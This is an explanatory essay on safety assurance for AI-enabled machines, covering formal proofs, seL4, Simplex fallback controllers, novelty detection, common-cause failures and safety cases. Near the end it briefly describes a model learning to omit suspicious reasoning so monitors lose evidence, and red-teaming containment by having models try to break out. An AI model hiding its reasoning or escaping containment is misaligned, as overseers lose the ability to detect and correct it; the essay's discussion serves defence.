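A car that makes ten decisions a second takes 36,000 steps in an hour. If ε is one in a million, the formula guarantees at least a 96.5% chance of a safe hour. To guarantee the aviation target of 10^-9 failures per hour, ε would have to be about 2.8 × 10^-14. If the developers estimate ε by comparing the model's predictions with real driving, the rule of three requires 3 billion hours without a wrong prediction, which is as long as they would need to test the finished car without any proof. They might be able to reuse the result for later versions of the car that drive in the same conditions. But to justify a much smaller ε, they would need something other than a count of wrong predictions, such as a physical law.

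Errors in the model matter more when an AI system searches for plans that pass the verifier. Suppose the system proposes 10,000 plans for a difficult task. Ten of them are good, and the verifier approves them. It also approves one dangerous plan because the model is wrong about it. The model is wrong about only one plan in 10,000, but one in 11 approved plans is dangerous. Dalrymple and colleagues warn of a similar problem with specifications, known as Goodhart's law. A measure that normally tracks harm well may stop doing so when a capable system optimises for it.

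### The price of a cautious model

Dalrymple and colleagues recommend conservative over-approximation where feasible, meaning that the world model allows everything that could really happen and probably more. They suggest modelling people with a set of possible behaviours, rather than a prediction of what a pedestrian will do. The verifier then has to show that the system is safe for every behaviour in the set. Developers don't need an example of a child chasing a ball into the road, as long as the set includes that movement.

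The cost depends on how large the set is. Suppose a pedestrian stands d metres from the car's lane and can move at up to u metres per second. The car travels at v metres per second and brakes at 8 metres per second every second, starting as soon as the pedestrian moves. It needs v/8 seconds to stop, and the pedestrian needs at least d/u seconds to reach the lane. The car is therefore sure to be stationary by then if

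v ≤ 8d/u.

For a pedestrian 2 metres from the lane, the proof permits these speeds:

| What the model allows the pedestrian to do | Highest speed permitted |
|---|---|
| Walk at up to 2 metres per second | 8 metres per second (29 km/h) |
| Run at up to 12.5 metres per second, faster than any recorded sprinter | 1.28 metres per second (4.6 km/h) |
| Appear in the lane at any moment | 0 |

If the world model assumes that pedestrians never exceed walking speed, the car is useful, but the assumption is false whenever somebody runs. Raising the limit to sprinting speed makes the assumption almost certainly true of people on foot, but the car must then pass every pedestrian at walking pace. The car can't move at all near a pavement if the model allows every possibility, as in the strongest kind of world model, where the specification must hold in every possible world.

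Engineers could recover some speed by treating a person's sudden sprint into the road as improbable. They would then need to estimate from data how often this rare event happens.

Over-approximation therefore avoids the problem only where a limit is based on something firmer than the collected examples and still lets the system do something useful. It also works only for quantities in the model. A generous limit on pedestrians' speed does not account for a falling tree, or for someone the car's sensors cannot detect behind a parked van.

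### Is the effort worth it?

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software testing tool, gives three reasons people promote formal verification for AI and argues that none is sufficient.

In reply to people who hope to verify the AI model itself, Hatfield-Dodds argues that even a small language model has a few billion parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. The vision transformers in the 2026 verification competition were far smaller, which supports this point. But guaranteed safe AI allows a verifier that checks only the model's outputs, and the objection does not apply to that approach.

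Others hope to prove the whole system safe using a world model. Hatfield-Dodds objects that this moves the problem to the model, because someone still has to show that it matches reality. He would rather spend the time on threat modelling, asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't be a problem. Threat modelling takes less work, and a world model can omit an overturned lorry just as easily as a list of threats can. But a formal model can reveal combinations that a list misses, such as the measurement error and the brake delay that were each tolerable alone but together caused a crash.

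The third proposal is to use AI to write formally verified software. Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports this as one of a varied set of safety methods, but he doubts that it can replace work on the safety of general AI systems, because hand-written programs will not match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. Restricting AI to being a tool would not help for long either, since someone can repeatedly ask the tool for the best next action and carry out its answer.

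### An operating system with a proof

Verified software is also where the supporters of formal proof have their best evidence. An operating-system kernel controls the memory and processor time of every other program on a computer, so if it fails, everything else may fail too. seL4 is a small kernel of about 10,000 to 12,000 lines. According to Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, its developers have proved three main things:

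- The kernel's code in the C language implements its formal specification.
- Under that specification, the kernel can enforce confidentiality, integrity and availability. It can stop one program from reading another's secrets, altering its data or using up its memory.
- The machine code behaves as the proof assumes the C code does, so nobody has to trust the compiler that translated it.

If the proof's assumptions hold, the seL4 kernel can't crash or access an array out of bounds. It has protected autonomous aircraft for years, and the carmaker NIO has used it in electric cars since 2024. At a hacking conference in 2021, the US defence research agency DARPA invited people to take over a drone that ran seL4, and nobody compromised the system.

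The first proof of the C code took 11 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,500 lines of program. Heiser says the effort grows with the square of the specification's size, so a specification ten times as large would take about 1,100 person-years. Dividing the system into separate modules can reduce the effort, but a kernel this small doesn't have many separate parts.

The seL4 proofs still depend on assumptions, which the developers list in *What the Proofs Assume*. The current proof does not cover about 340 lines of assembly code on one type of processor or about 1,200 lines of start-up code, so this code is assumed to be correct. The proofs also assume that the hardware works as the formal model predicts, and that devices that can write to memory without going through the processor are absent or well behaved. Heiser adds that the proofs currently cover only one processor core, and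 that "all bets are off" if the hardware misbehaves. In an attack called Rowhammer, for example, a program accesses some memory cells so often that neighbouring ones change.

The confidentiality proof assumes that the hardware model includes every channel through which information can travel, which is known to be false because the model leaves out timing. Suppose the kernel forbids program A from sending anything to program B, but both use the same cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data. A fills the cache with its own data to send a 1 and leaves the cache alone to send a 0. B then times how long it takes to read its own data. A slow read means 1 and a fast read means 0. Neither program has touched the other's memory, so the proof is still valid, but A can pass a secret to B one bit at a time.

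In this case, engineers can change the world to match the model. Sison (2026) explains in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* that the kernel could close such channels if the processor let it divide or clear everything the programs share and then wait until a fixed time before starting the next program. Many ordinary processors lack some of these functions, but a research processor now has them, and Sison's group is working on a proof for seL4. The nearest equivalent for a warehouse cart would be a fence that keeps people out.

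Sison also describes a gap between the kernel and the programs that run on it. When a program waits for a signal from another program, developers expect it to resume as the reference manual describes. A separate proof about code running on seL4 had assumed this behaviour, but nobody had proved that the kernel's specification provides it. Both proofs could be correct, but the kernel's proof did not guarantee what the other proof assumed. The missing proofs are almost complete for some cases.

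seL4 shows that engineers can prove important properties of real, deployed software down to its machine code, and can reduce what remains to a fairly short list of specific assumptions. That is strong evidence against anyone who dismisses formal proof as purely academic. It is much weaker evidence for proofs about physical harm. The people at the conference failed to take over the drone, but a drone that nobody can take over may still fly into a power line. seL4's developers themselves say that mathematical proof gives no absolute guarantees about the physical world.

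### Digital properties and physical harm

Memory isolation suits formal proof because it concerns bits in a computer and rules that engineers wrote. If a rule is hard to verify, they can often redesign it. Whether a machine injures someone also depends on the weather and on people's bodies and behaviour, which engineers did not design.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest proving that a machine that makes DNA cannot make certain pathogens. If the specification is a list of forbidden sequences, this is mostly a digital property, since software can compare each order with the list. The proof would still depend on the hardware making only what the software approved, and it would not cover a dangerous sequence missing from the list. Dalrymple and colleagues also propose a more ambitious system that would verify that a sequence's risk of harmful uses is below a set limit. Its world model would have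 to connect molecular structure with disease. Hatfield-Dodds says proving DNA safe for humans would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He may be exaggerating, but his objection applies to the ambitious proposal and hardly at all to the list.

Digital proofs can still support part of a physical safety argument. In a car, a verified kernel could stop a faulty entertainment program from overwriting the distance module's weights. This would help establish premise 1, that the running module computes the function the verifier examined. The kernel would not stop a technician from loading the wrong weights, or make the car recognise an overturned lorry.

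The Safeguarded AI programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which Dalrymple led at first, has since moved towards digital properties. Its original 2024 plan was to show that advanced AI could work in safety-critical areas under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind verified "gatekeepers". In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the programme dropped its plan to fund a team to develop specialised AI for this work because he expected ordinary frontier models to acquire many of the necessary abilities soon anyway. His leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for critical infrastructure that now communicates over the internet, such as power grids and water systems.

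In May 2026, the programme's new director, Ammann, set out its revised plans in *Safeguarded AI*. The programme has moved £18 million from training AI models to building verification tools, and its first applications are in cybersecurity. Ammann also thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely than before. Neither she nor Dalrymple gives the difficulty of modelling the physical world as a reason for the change, so critics can't fairly say the programme has given up. It still hopes to reach energy grids, transport and medical devices. Where scientific models involve uncertain causes, as with climate or epidemics, Ammann says the aim may have to shift from proving correctness to proving consistency.

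The programme's main bet is that AI will make proofs much easier to produce. This is plausible, because an untrusted AI system can search for a proof while a small, trusted program checks it. But this wouldn't make a world model more accurate. Ammann expects that as AI does more of the proving, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, and the programme funds tools to help people examine these. For example, a verified firewall might guarantee that only authorised commands reach a power station, but showing that those commands are safe would still require an accurate model of the grid.

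## Combining proofs with testing, monitoring and fallback

A power company without an accurate model of its grid can still try new commands on a small part of the network, measure what happens, and disconnect a line automatically if the current rises too high. These precautions make an accident less likely in cases that a proof doesn't cover, though they don't prove that the commands are safe.

Engineers can protect a system with a learned module in the same way. A guarantee about the module implies that the whole system is safe only with four further premises, which concern the running code, the inputs and the property, the other parts of the system, and the exclusion of every hazard. The usual methods support different premises.

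| Method | 1. Running code | 2. Inputs and property | 3. Other parts | 4. Every hazard | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Module proof | Only if it models the deployed arithmetic | No | No | No | Inputs outside X, wrong properties |
| System-level testing | Yes, for the tested version and cases | In the sampled situations | In the sampled situations | May reveal an unlisted hazard | Rare events |
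| Hazard analysis | No | Suggests which properties matter | Lists assumptions to check | Gives the main support | Hazards nobody thinks of |
| Runtime monitoring | Can check the weights file | Detects measurable departures from X | Detects measurable faults | No | Anything it does not measure |
| Fallback control | Limits harm from a faulty module | Limits harm from inputs outside X | Only if it does not need the faulty part | Only for hazards it was built to prevent | Late switches, faults in shared parts |
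| Incident reporting | After a failure | After a failure | After a failure | Adds new hazards to the list | The first accident of each kind |

For the warehouse cart, a short test drive would probably reveal the wrong weights file. A monitor that compares commanded with measured braking would detect the worn brake pad. Neither would help much with the sliding load, unless a load happened to slide during the test.

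Hazard analysis could find that problem on paper. The National Academies describe the usual sequence, in which engineers identify hazards, estimate how likely and serious each one is, develop a mitigation and turn it into requirements. One way to find hazards is to ask what happens if each command comes too late, too weakly or too strongly. Asking what happens if the cart brakes too strongly would lead engineers to consider its load.

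Suppose a load starts to slide when the cart slows by more than 3 metres per second every second, and full braking slows it by 5. The braking fraction must then be at most 0.6, and still at least half the speed. The cart's function never exceeds 0.5, so a verifier can prove that it stays within the new limit too. But above 1.2 metres per second no function can meet both requirements, so the engineers have to limit the cart's speed or tie down the load.

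### A learned controller with a verified fallback

The Simplex design lets engineers use a learned controller that they cannot verify. A runtime monitor checks what the controller is about to do, and a switching rule hands control to a simpler, verified fallback controller if the action is too risky.

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines two sets of states. Admissible states satisfy all the safety limits. Recoverable states are a subset of the admissible states within which the fallback controller can keep the system for ever. A car travelling towards a stationary lorry at 20 metres per second, and 10 metres away from it, is in an admissible state because it has not hit anything, but the state is not recoverable because the car needs 25 metres to stop.

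Suppose this car makes ten decisions a second. Its learned controller can accelerate by up to 3 metres per second every second, and its fallback controller always brakes fully, at 8. A state is recoverable if the gap is at least v²/16, where v is the speed. The design then works as follows:

1. The learned controller proposes an action, say accelerating at 3.
2. The monitor calculates the result after a tenth of a second. From 20 metres per second, the car would cover 2.02 metres and reach 20.3 metres per second.
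3. The switching rule checks whether that predicted state is recoverable. At 20.3 metres per second the car needs 25.76 metres to stop, so the present gap must be at least 27.77 metres (allowing for rounding).
4. If the gap is long enough, the car carries out the proposed action. If it is too short, the fallback controller brakes.

The rule has to test whether the car will still be able to stop at the next check. Suppose it tested only whether the car could stop now, and the gap was 25.5 metres. The car could stop, so the rule would let it accelerate. At the next check, the gap would be less than 23.5 metres. The fallback controller would brake as hard as it could, but the car would hit the lorry at 6 metres per second.

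Designers can also avoid a late switch by adding a fixed margin based on how fast the state can change. If the car never exceeds 30 metres per second, the gap minus the stopping distance shrinks by at most 4.1 metres in a tenth of a second. A rule with this margin needs no prediction, but at 20 metres per second it switches when the gap is 29.1 metres, which is earlier than necessary.

To show that the car never hits the lorry, the engineers must prove four things:

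- No recoverable state is a collision.
- From every recoverable state, the fallback controller keeps the car in recoverable states.
- Whenever the switching rule accepts an action, the next state is recoverable.
- The monitor, the switching rule and the fallback controller run correctly in every cycle.

If the car starts in a recoverable state, it then stays in one by induction. The proof uses no property of the learned controller, which might propose anything the car can physically do. (A control envelope gives a similar rule, but engineers can use it to verify the network beforehand instead of checking each action.)

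The fourth item is easy to overlook. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that an operating system fault can crash the monitor or the fallback controller, which invalidates the guarantee. A verified kernel such as seL4 could help.

The monitor also takes the gap and the speed as inputs. If a learned module estimates the gap with a proven error of at most 1 metre, the rule can subtract 1 metre from every estimate, so the module-level guarantee contributes directly to safety. But if the module does not detect an overturned lorry, the monitor calculates as if the road were empty, and the fallback controller never takes over.

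Rueß and Burton observe that a Simplex design effectively takes the learned component off the safety-critical path. They think this suits only a fairly small class of systems, in which some learned functions are added to conventional automation, because it does not support real autonomy or learning during operation. Their view seems right for systems that rely on cameras in open surroundings, where the monitor itself depends on perception, but it is less convincing for a learned controller with good measurements of position and speed.

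### Finding and leaving the safe region

An aircraft in flight can't use stopping as its fallback, the way a car usually can. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which keeps aircraft from hitting the ground. Its fallback is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up. The pilot can be the unverified controller in such a design, because the safety argument doesn't depend on the kind of controller.

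Calculating the recoverable states is the difficult part for many machines. According to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), this limits how well anyone can design the switching rule. The fallback controller interrupts the learned one unnecessarily if engineers underestimate the set of recoverable states, and the switch may come too late if they overestimate it.

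In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) describe a system that checks proposed sequences of commands during operation instead of calculating the whole set in advance. It stores a sequence that has passed and carries it out if no new one passes in time. They prove the design safe without verifying either controller beforehand, and apply it to groups of F-16 aircraft whose neural networks occasionally produce unsafe commands. The computer has to finish its checks within each control cycle, and the checks rely on a model of how the aircraft fly.

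Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) note in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that in the traditional design, the fallback controller keeps control permanently after a switch. This is safe, but it means that an unnecessary alarm shuts out the learned controller for good. They add a rule for returning control to the learned controller, and retrain it to make unsafe actions less likely. Such retraining would invalidate a module-level guarantee, but the Simplex argument does not depend on one.

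Returning control from the fallback controller too soon can cause rapid switching, and a system that is stable under either controller alone may become unstable when they alternate. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) therefore keeps the fallback controller in control for a minimum time, until it has stabilised the system.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A speed monitor compares a number with a limit. Monitoring camera images is much harder because nobody can specify the set of images that a network handles well. The National Academies recommend two kinds of detector. The first checks whether the system is inside its operating domain, for instance by using satellite positioning to confirm that a car is on a motorway and a camera to check for fog. This detector will also make mistakes if it relies on a learned component. The second is a novelty detector, which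 raises an alarm when an object is unlike anything the network was trained on.

A novelty detector usually compares the network's internal description of an object with its descriptions of familiar objects. The National Academies call deep learning "lazy" because a network learns only the features it needs for its training task. Suppose a network distinguishes lorries from bridges with two numbers between 0 and 1, one for long horizontal edges and one for wheels near the ground. A typical lorry scores 0.8 for edges and 0.9 for wheels, and a typical bridge scores 0.9 and 0.1.

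An overturned lorry has long edges and no wheels near the ground, so it might score 0.85 and 0.1. This is only 0.05 away from a typical bridge, so the detector would treat the lorry as familiar. A camel scoring 0.2 and 0 would be far from both and would raise the alarm. The detector can only use differences the network has learned to represent, and every lorry in training was upright.

Even when an unfamiliar object does look different to the network, the designers have to choose how different it must be to raise an alarm. Imagine a detector that gives every picture a novelty score. For familiar pictures, the scores follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Unfamiliar objects have the same spread around a different average. With ten pictures a second, the results would be:

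| Alarm threshold | False alarms per hour | Detected if the average score is 6 | Detected if it is 3 | Detected if it is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 819 | more than 99.9% | 84% | 2% |
| 3 | 49 | 99.9% | 50% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 1 | 98% | 16% | 0.003% |

At the highest threshold, the detector raises only one false alarm an hour but misses most of the moderately unusual objects. The overturned lorry belongs in the last column, because the network's description of it is as ordinary as its description of any bridge. For such an object, lowering the threshold mainly adds false alarms. The false alarms would probably come in clusters, so the driver would notice fewer interruptions than the table suggests.

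The harm a false alarm does depends on the response. If the car responds by stopping on a motorway, one false alarm an hour is dangerous. The National Academies suggest milder responses, such as turning up the headlights or slowing down to give the camera time for a better view. Designers can choose a lower alarm threshold for a car that slows briefly than for one that stops, because more false alarms are acceptable.

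Nobody can measure a detector's performance on kinds of object that nobody has thought of. Developers can keep some unusual objects out of the training data and count how many the detector finds, but a detection rate of 95% would describe its performance on those objects only. The National Academies warn that the rate carries over to unforeseen kinds of object only if the known ones are representative of them, and that developers cannot test this before the system is in use.

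### When safeguards fail together

Designers often use several safeguards in the hope that at least one will work. Suppose two safeguards each fail in 1% of cases. If their failures are independent, both fail in

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 0.01% of cases.

Now suppose 10% of each safeguard's failures have a common cause that defeats both. This happens in 0.1% of cases. The remaining failures, 0.9% for each safeguard, are independent and coincide by chance in 0.0081% of cases. The joint rate is therefore

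0.001 + 0.009² ≈ 0.0011, or about 0.11% of cases.

This 0.108% failure rate is roughly eleven times what it would be if the two safeguards failed independently, and most of it comes from the common cause. Adding a third safeguard with the same weakness would reduce the rate only to 0.100%. Halving the common-cause share of failures, from 10% to 5%, would reduce the rate for two safeguards to 0.059%. Making two safeguards different is therefore much more useful than adding a third of the same kind.

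A learned module and its monitor share a common cause of failure if developers train them on the same incomplete data. Suppose one obstacle in 1,000 is of a kind missing from the data, such as an overturned lorry, and both networks always miss it. Each network also independently misses 0.9% of the remaining obstacles. Together they miss about 0.11% of all obstacles, as in the calculation above.

The developers would not see this in their tests if the test pictures came from the same collection. Those pictures contain no overturned lorries, so both networks would miss the same obstacle in 0.0081% of cases, exactly the rate expected if their errors were independent. The developers would have good statistical evidence that the monitor was an independent check, and they would underestimate the rate of joint failure by a factor of 13.

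Using a different type of network for the monitor would not help if neither network's training data included an overturned lorry. A different sensor, such as radar, might help because a lorry on its side still reflects radio waves. But if the car's software ignores radar echoes from stationary objects to avoid braking for bridges, the radar may fail in the same situation as the camera.

*Safe-SDL* (2026), a safety framework for laboratories in which AI plans experiments and robots carry them out, describes a case where a different kind of measurement was needed. A synthesis produced an unexpected by-product along with the intended compound. The laboratory checked the result with mass spectrometry, which separates molecules by their mass-to-charge ratio, but the two substances had the same ratio. The system treated the synthesis as successful and continued to the next steps, which produced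 a complex mixture. A second mass spectrometer would probably have missed the by-product too. The remedy was to add nuclear magnetic resonance, which responds to how the atoms in a molecule are connected.

People can also be a common cause of failure. The National Academies recommend that a separate team verify the system using data it collects itself. They also suggest that several teams write the requirements independently, and regard close agreement as an important sign that the requirements are valid. Agreement is weaker evidence that nothing is missing, because teams that have had the same education and read the same accident reports may all forget the same event.

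Some of the best independent safeguards contain no software. *Safe-SDL* describes pressure vessels with relief valves and rupture disks, which open when the pressure gets too high, even if the whole control system has failed. The rubber buffer at the bottom of the cart's ramp works the same way. Such devices protect only against hazards that engineers can limit physically, so they offer little help when a system misreads a street scene.

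### Checks outside the learned module

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, argue that developers should design systems that use AI models safely instead of trying to make the models themselves safe. Nobody knows exactly how a learned component works, so they would treat it as an untrusted black box and check it from outside during operation. They also want defence in depth, with several safeguards arranged so that no single failure can cause an accident.

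Bloomfield and Rushby's position paper is two pages long and reports no experiments, but its argument is strong when a conventional program can check the output. For example, software can check whether a planned route crosses a known obstacle without understanding how the planner found the route. For perception, they accept that the guard may itself need AI. They require such a guard to be diverse and "demonstrably more reliable" than the component it monitors, but greater reliability is hard to show for rare events.

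The laboratories in *Safe-SDL* use checks of this kind. In one example, an AI planner proposes adding a catalyst to a reaction all at once. A simulation predicts that the temperature will reach 300 °C, more than the reactor can handle, so a program called the safety kernel rejects the command. The planner then proposes adding the catalyst in drops over 30 minutes, and the safety kernel accepts this plan. Another layer, close to the equipment, can change or refuse commands that would break a safety limit.

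*Safe-SDL* claims that no single failure can cause physical harm without getting past several independent layers. But the safety kernel checks the simulation's results, so if the simulation underestimates the heat, the check does too. The layer near the equipment is more independent because it uses live sensor readings, but it also needs a model of how the equipment responds.

*Safe-SDL* notes that in designs with a verified safety component, such as the robot architecture Safe-ROS, the verified parts are usually a small fraction of the code. Sensor drivers, communication and coordination between programs often get only conventional testing. This need not be a weakness if the verified part can block every dangerous action. But it still receives its information through the unverified drivers, and a driver that reports an old temperature could make it accept a dangerous command.

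Experience after deployment can reveal some of these gaps. Laboratories have reported overheated reactions, robot collisions and mistaken materials. According to *Safe-SDL*, investigations typically find that the operating domain was badly specified, that a sensor was missing, or that nobody had checked the AI's procedure well enough. These are mostly failures of the assumptions about inputs and other parts of the system. Near misses are especially useful because they have the same causes as accidents but do no harm. A record without incidents is weaker evidence. *Safe-SDL* proposes giving a system more autonomy after, typically, hundreds of incident-free operations, but 300 such operations only show with 95% confidence that the incident rate is at most 1%.

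In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, an agenda from October 2026, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues apply these ideas to machines that use foundation models, which are large general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots. They propose that a foundation model should help interpret the surroundings and suggest plans, but never control the machine directly. The model would first turn camera pictures into an explicit description of objects, positions and uncertainties. Conventional tools could then test and verify what the system does with that description, and a Simplex layer would enforce the safety limits during operation.

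The explicit description makes proofs possible, but Zheng and colleagues warn that if it omits a pedestrian, the later reasoning may be formally correct but based on a false picture of the road. They want each part to report its uncertainty, or answer "unknown", so that later parts don't treat a guess as a fact. This would help with a blurred pedestrian, but the network that mistook a lorry for a bridge might report very little uncertainty.

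Zheng and colleagues also distinguish proven limits from thresholds chosen by testing. The car's stopping distance follows from its braking power, but no formula determines how uncertain the camera must be before the car slows down. Developers can choose that threshold by testing near known failures, but the evidence for it is then only as strong as those tests. The agenda is a research plan, and it lists combining such different kinds of evidence into a claim about the whole system as an unsolved problem.

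### Putting the evidence into a safety case

Engineers combine this evidence in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The National Academies cite UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, which requires evidence and reasoning for every claim.

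For example, a manufacturer might claim that its car will not hit stationary vehicles on dry motorways in daylight. The safety case could break this down into five steps:

- If the distance estimate is right to within 1 metre and the brakes work, the car stops in time. The evidence is a proof.
- The estimate is right to within 1 metre on such roads. The evidence is a set of road tests.
- The brakes deliver the commanded force. The evidence is a monthly measurement.
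- The car runs the version that the engineers verified and tested. The evidence is an automatic check of its files.
- No other cause of such collisions matters on these roads. The evidence is the judgement of the people who did the hazard analysis.

A proof and a brake measurement support different steps of the safety argument, so nobody has to convert them into the same unit. The structure also shows which checks to repeat after a change, such as the road tests if the manufacturer retrains the distance module.

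A safety case can also hide a weak step. If the proof fills 300 pages and the hazard analysis half a page, a reader impressed by the proof may not notice that the hazard analysis is inadequate. A summary score makes the weak step even harder to see. If the manufacturer is 99.9% confident in each of the first four steps but only 50% confident in the last, the average is about 90%. But the argument needs all five steps, so it cannot justify more than 50% confidence in its conclusion. Zheng and colleagues likewise warn against reducing proofs, statistics and field observations to a single confidence score.

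Defenders of safety cases can reply that a safety case at least records the weak step where a reviewer can find it, whereas without one the step might never be written down. This is a good reply if reviewers look for the weakest step and have the power to stop the project. The people who write a safety case usually want the system approved, so they have little reason to draw attention to its weakest step.

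Zheng and colleagues add that the argument has to change during operation. They propose continuous assurance cases, in which new evidence can strengthen a claim or remove its support. For example, if the weather in a region changes, the car may still be safe, but tests done in the old weather no longer support the chosen threshold as strongly.

AI companies have begun to adopt safety cases for a different problem, the behaviour of powerful models during training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls for structured safety documentation before developers continue any reinforcement-learning run (training by reward) on a frontier model. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

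OpenAI's proposal combines three groups of safeguards, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*: training that discourages harmful actions, containment that stops the model from reaching outside systems, and live monitoring. To support the case for containment, OpenAI would have its own models try to break out. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, several senior managers would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the run. Training would also pause automatically if nobody acknowledged an urgent alarm in time. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, but in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, OpenAI also describes layered safeguards for deployment and says it has introduced safety cases.

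Training and monitoring could fail for the same reason. Some monitors read the reasoning a model writes before it acts. If the automated grader that assigns rewards during training could also read this reasoning, the model might learn to leave out suspicious thoughts, and the monitor would lose its evidence just when the training had failed. OpenAI therefore recommends that automated graders not see the model's reasoning.
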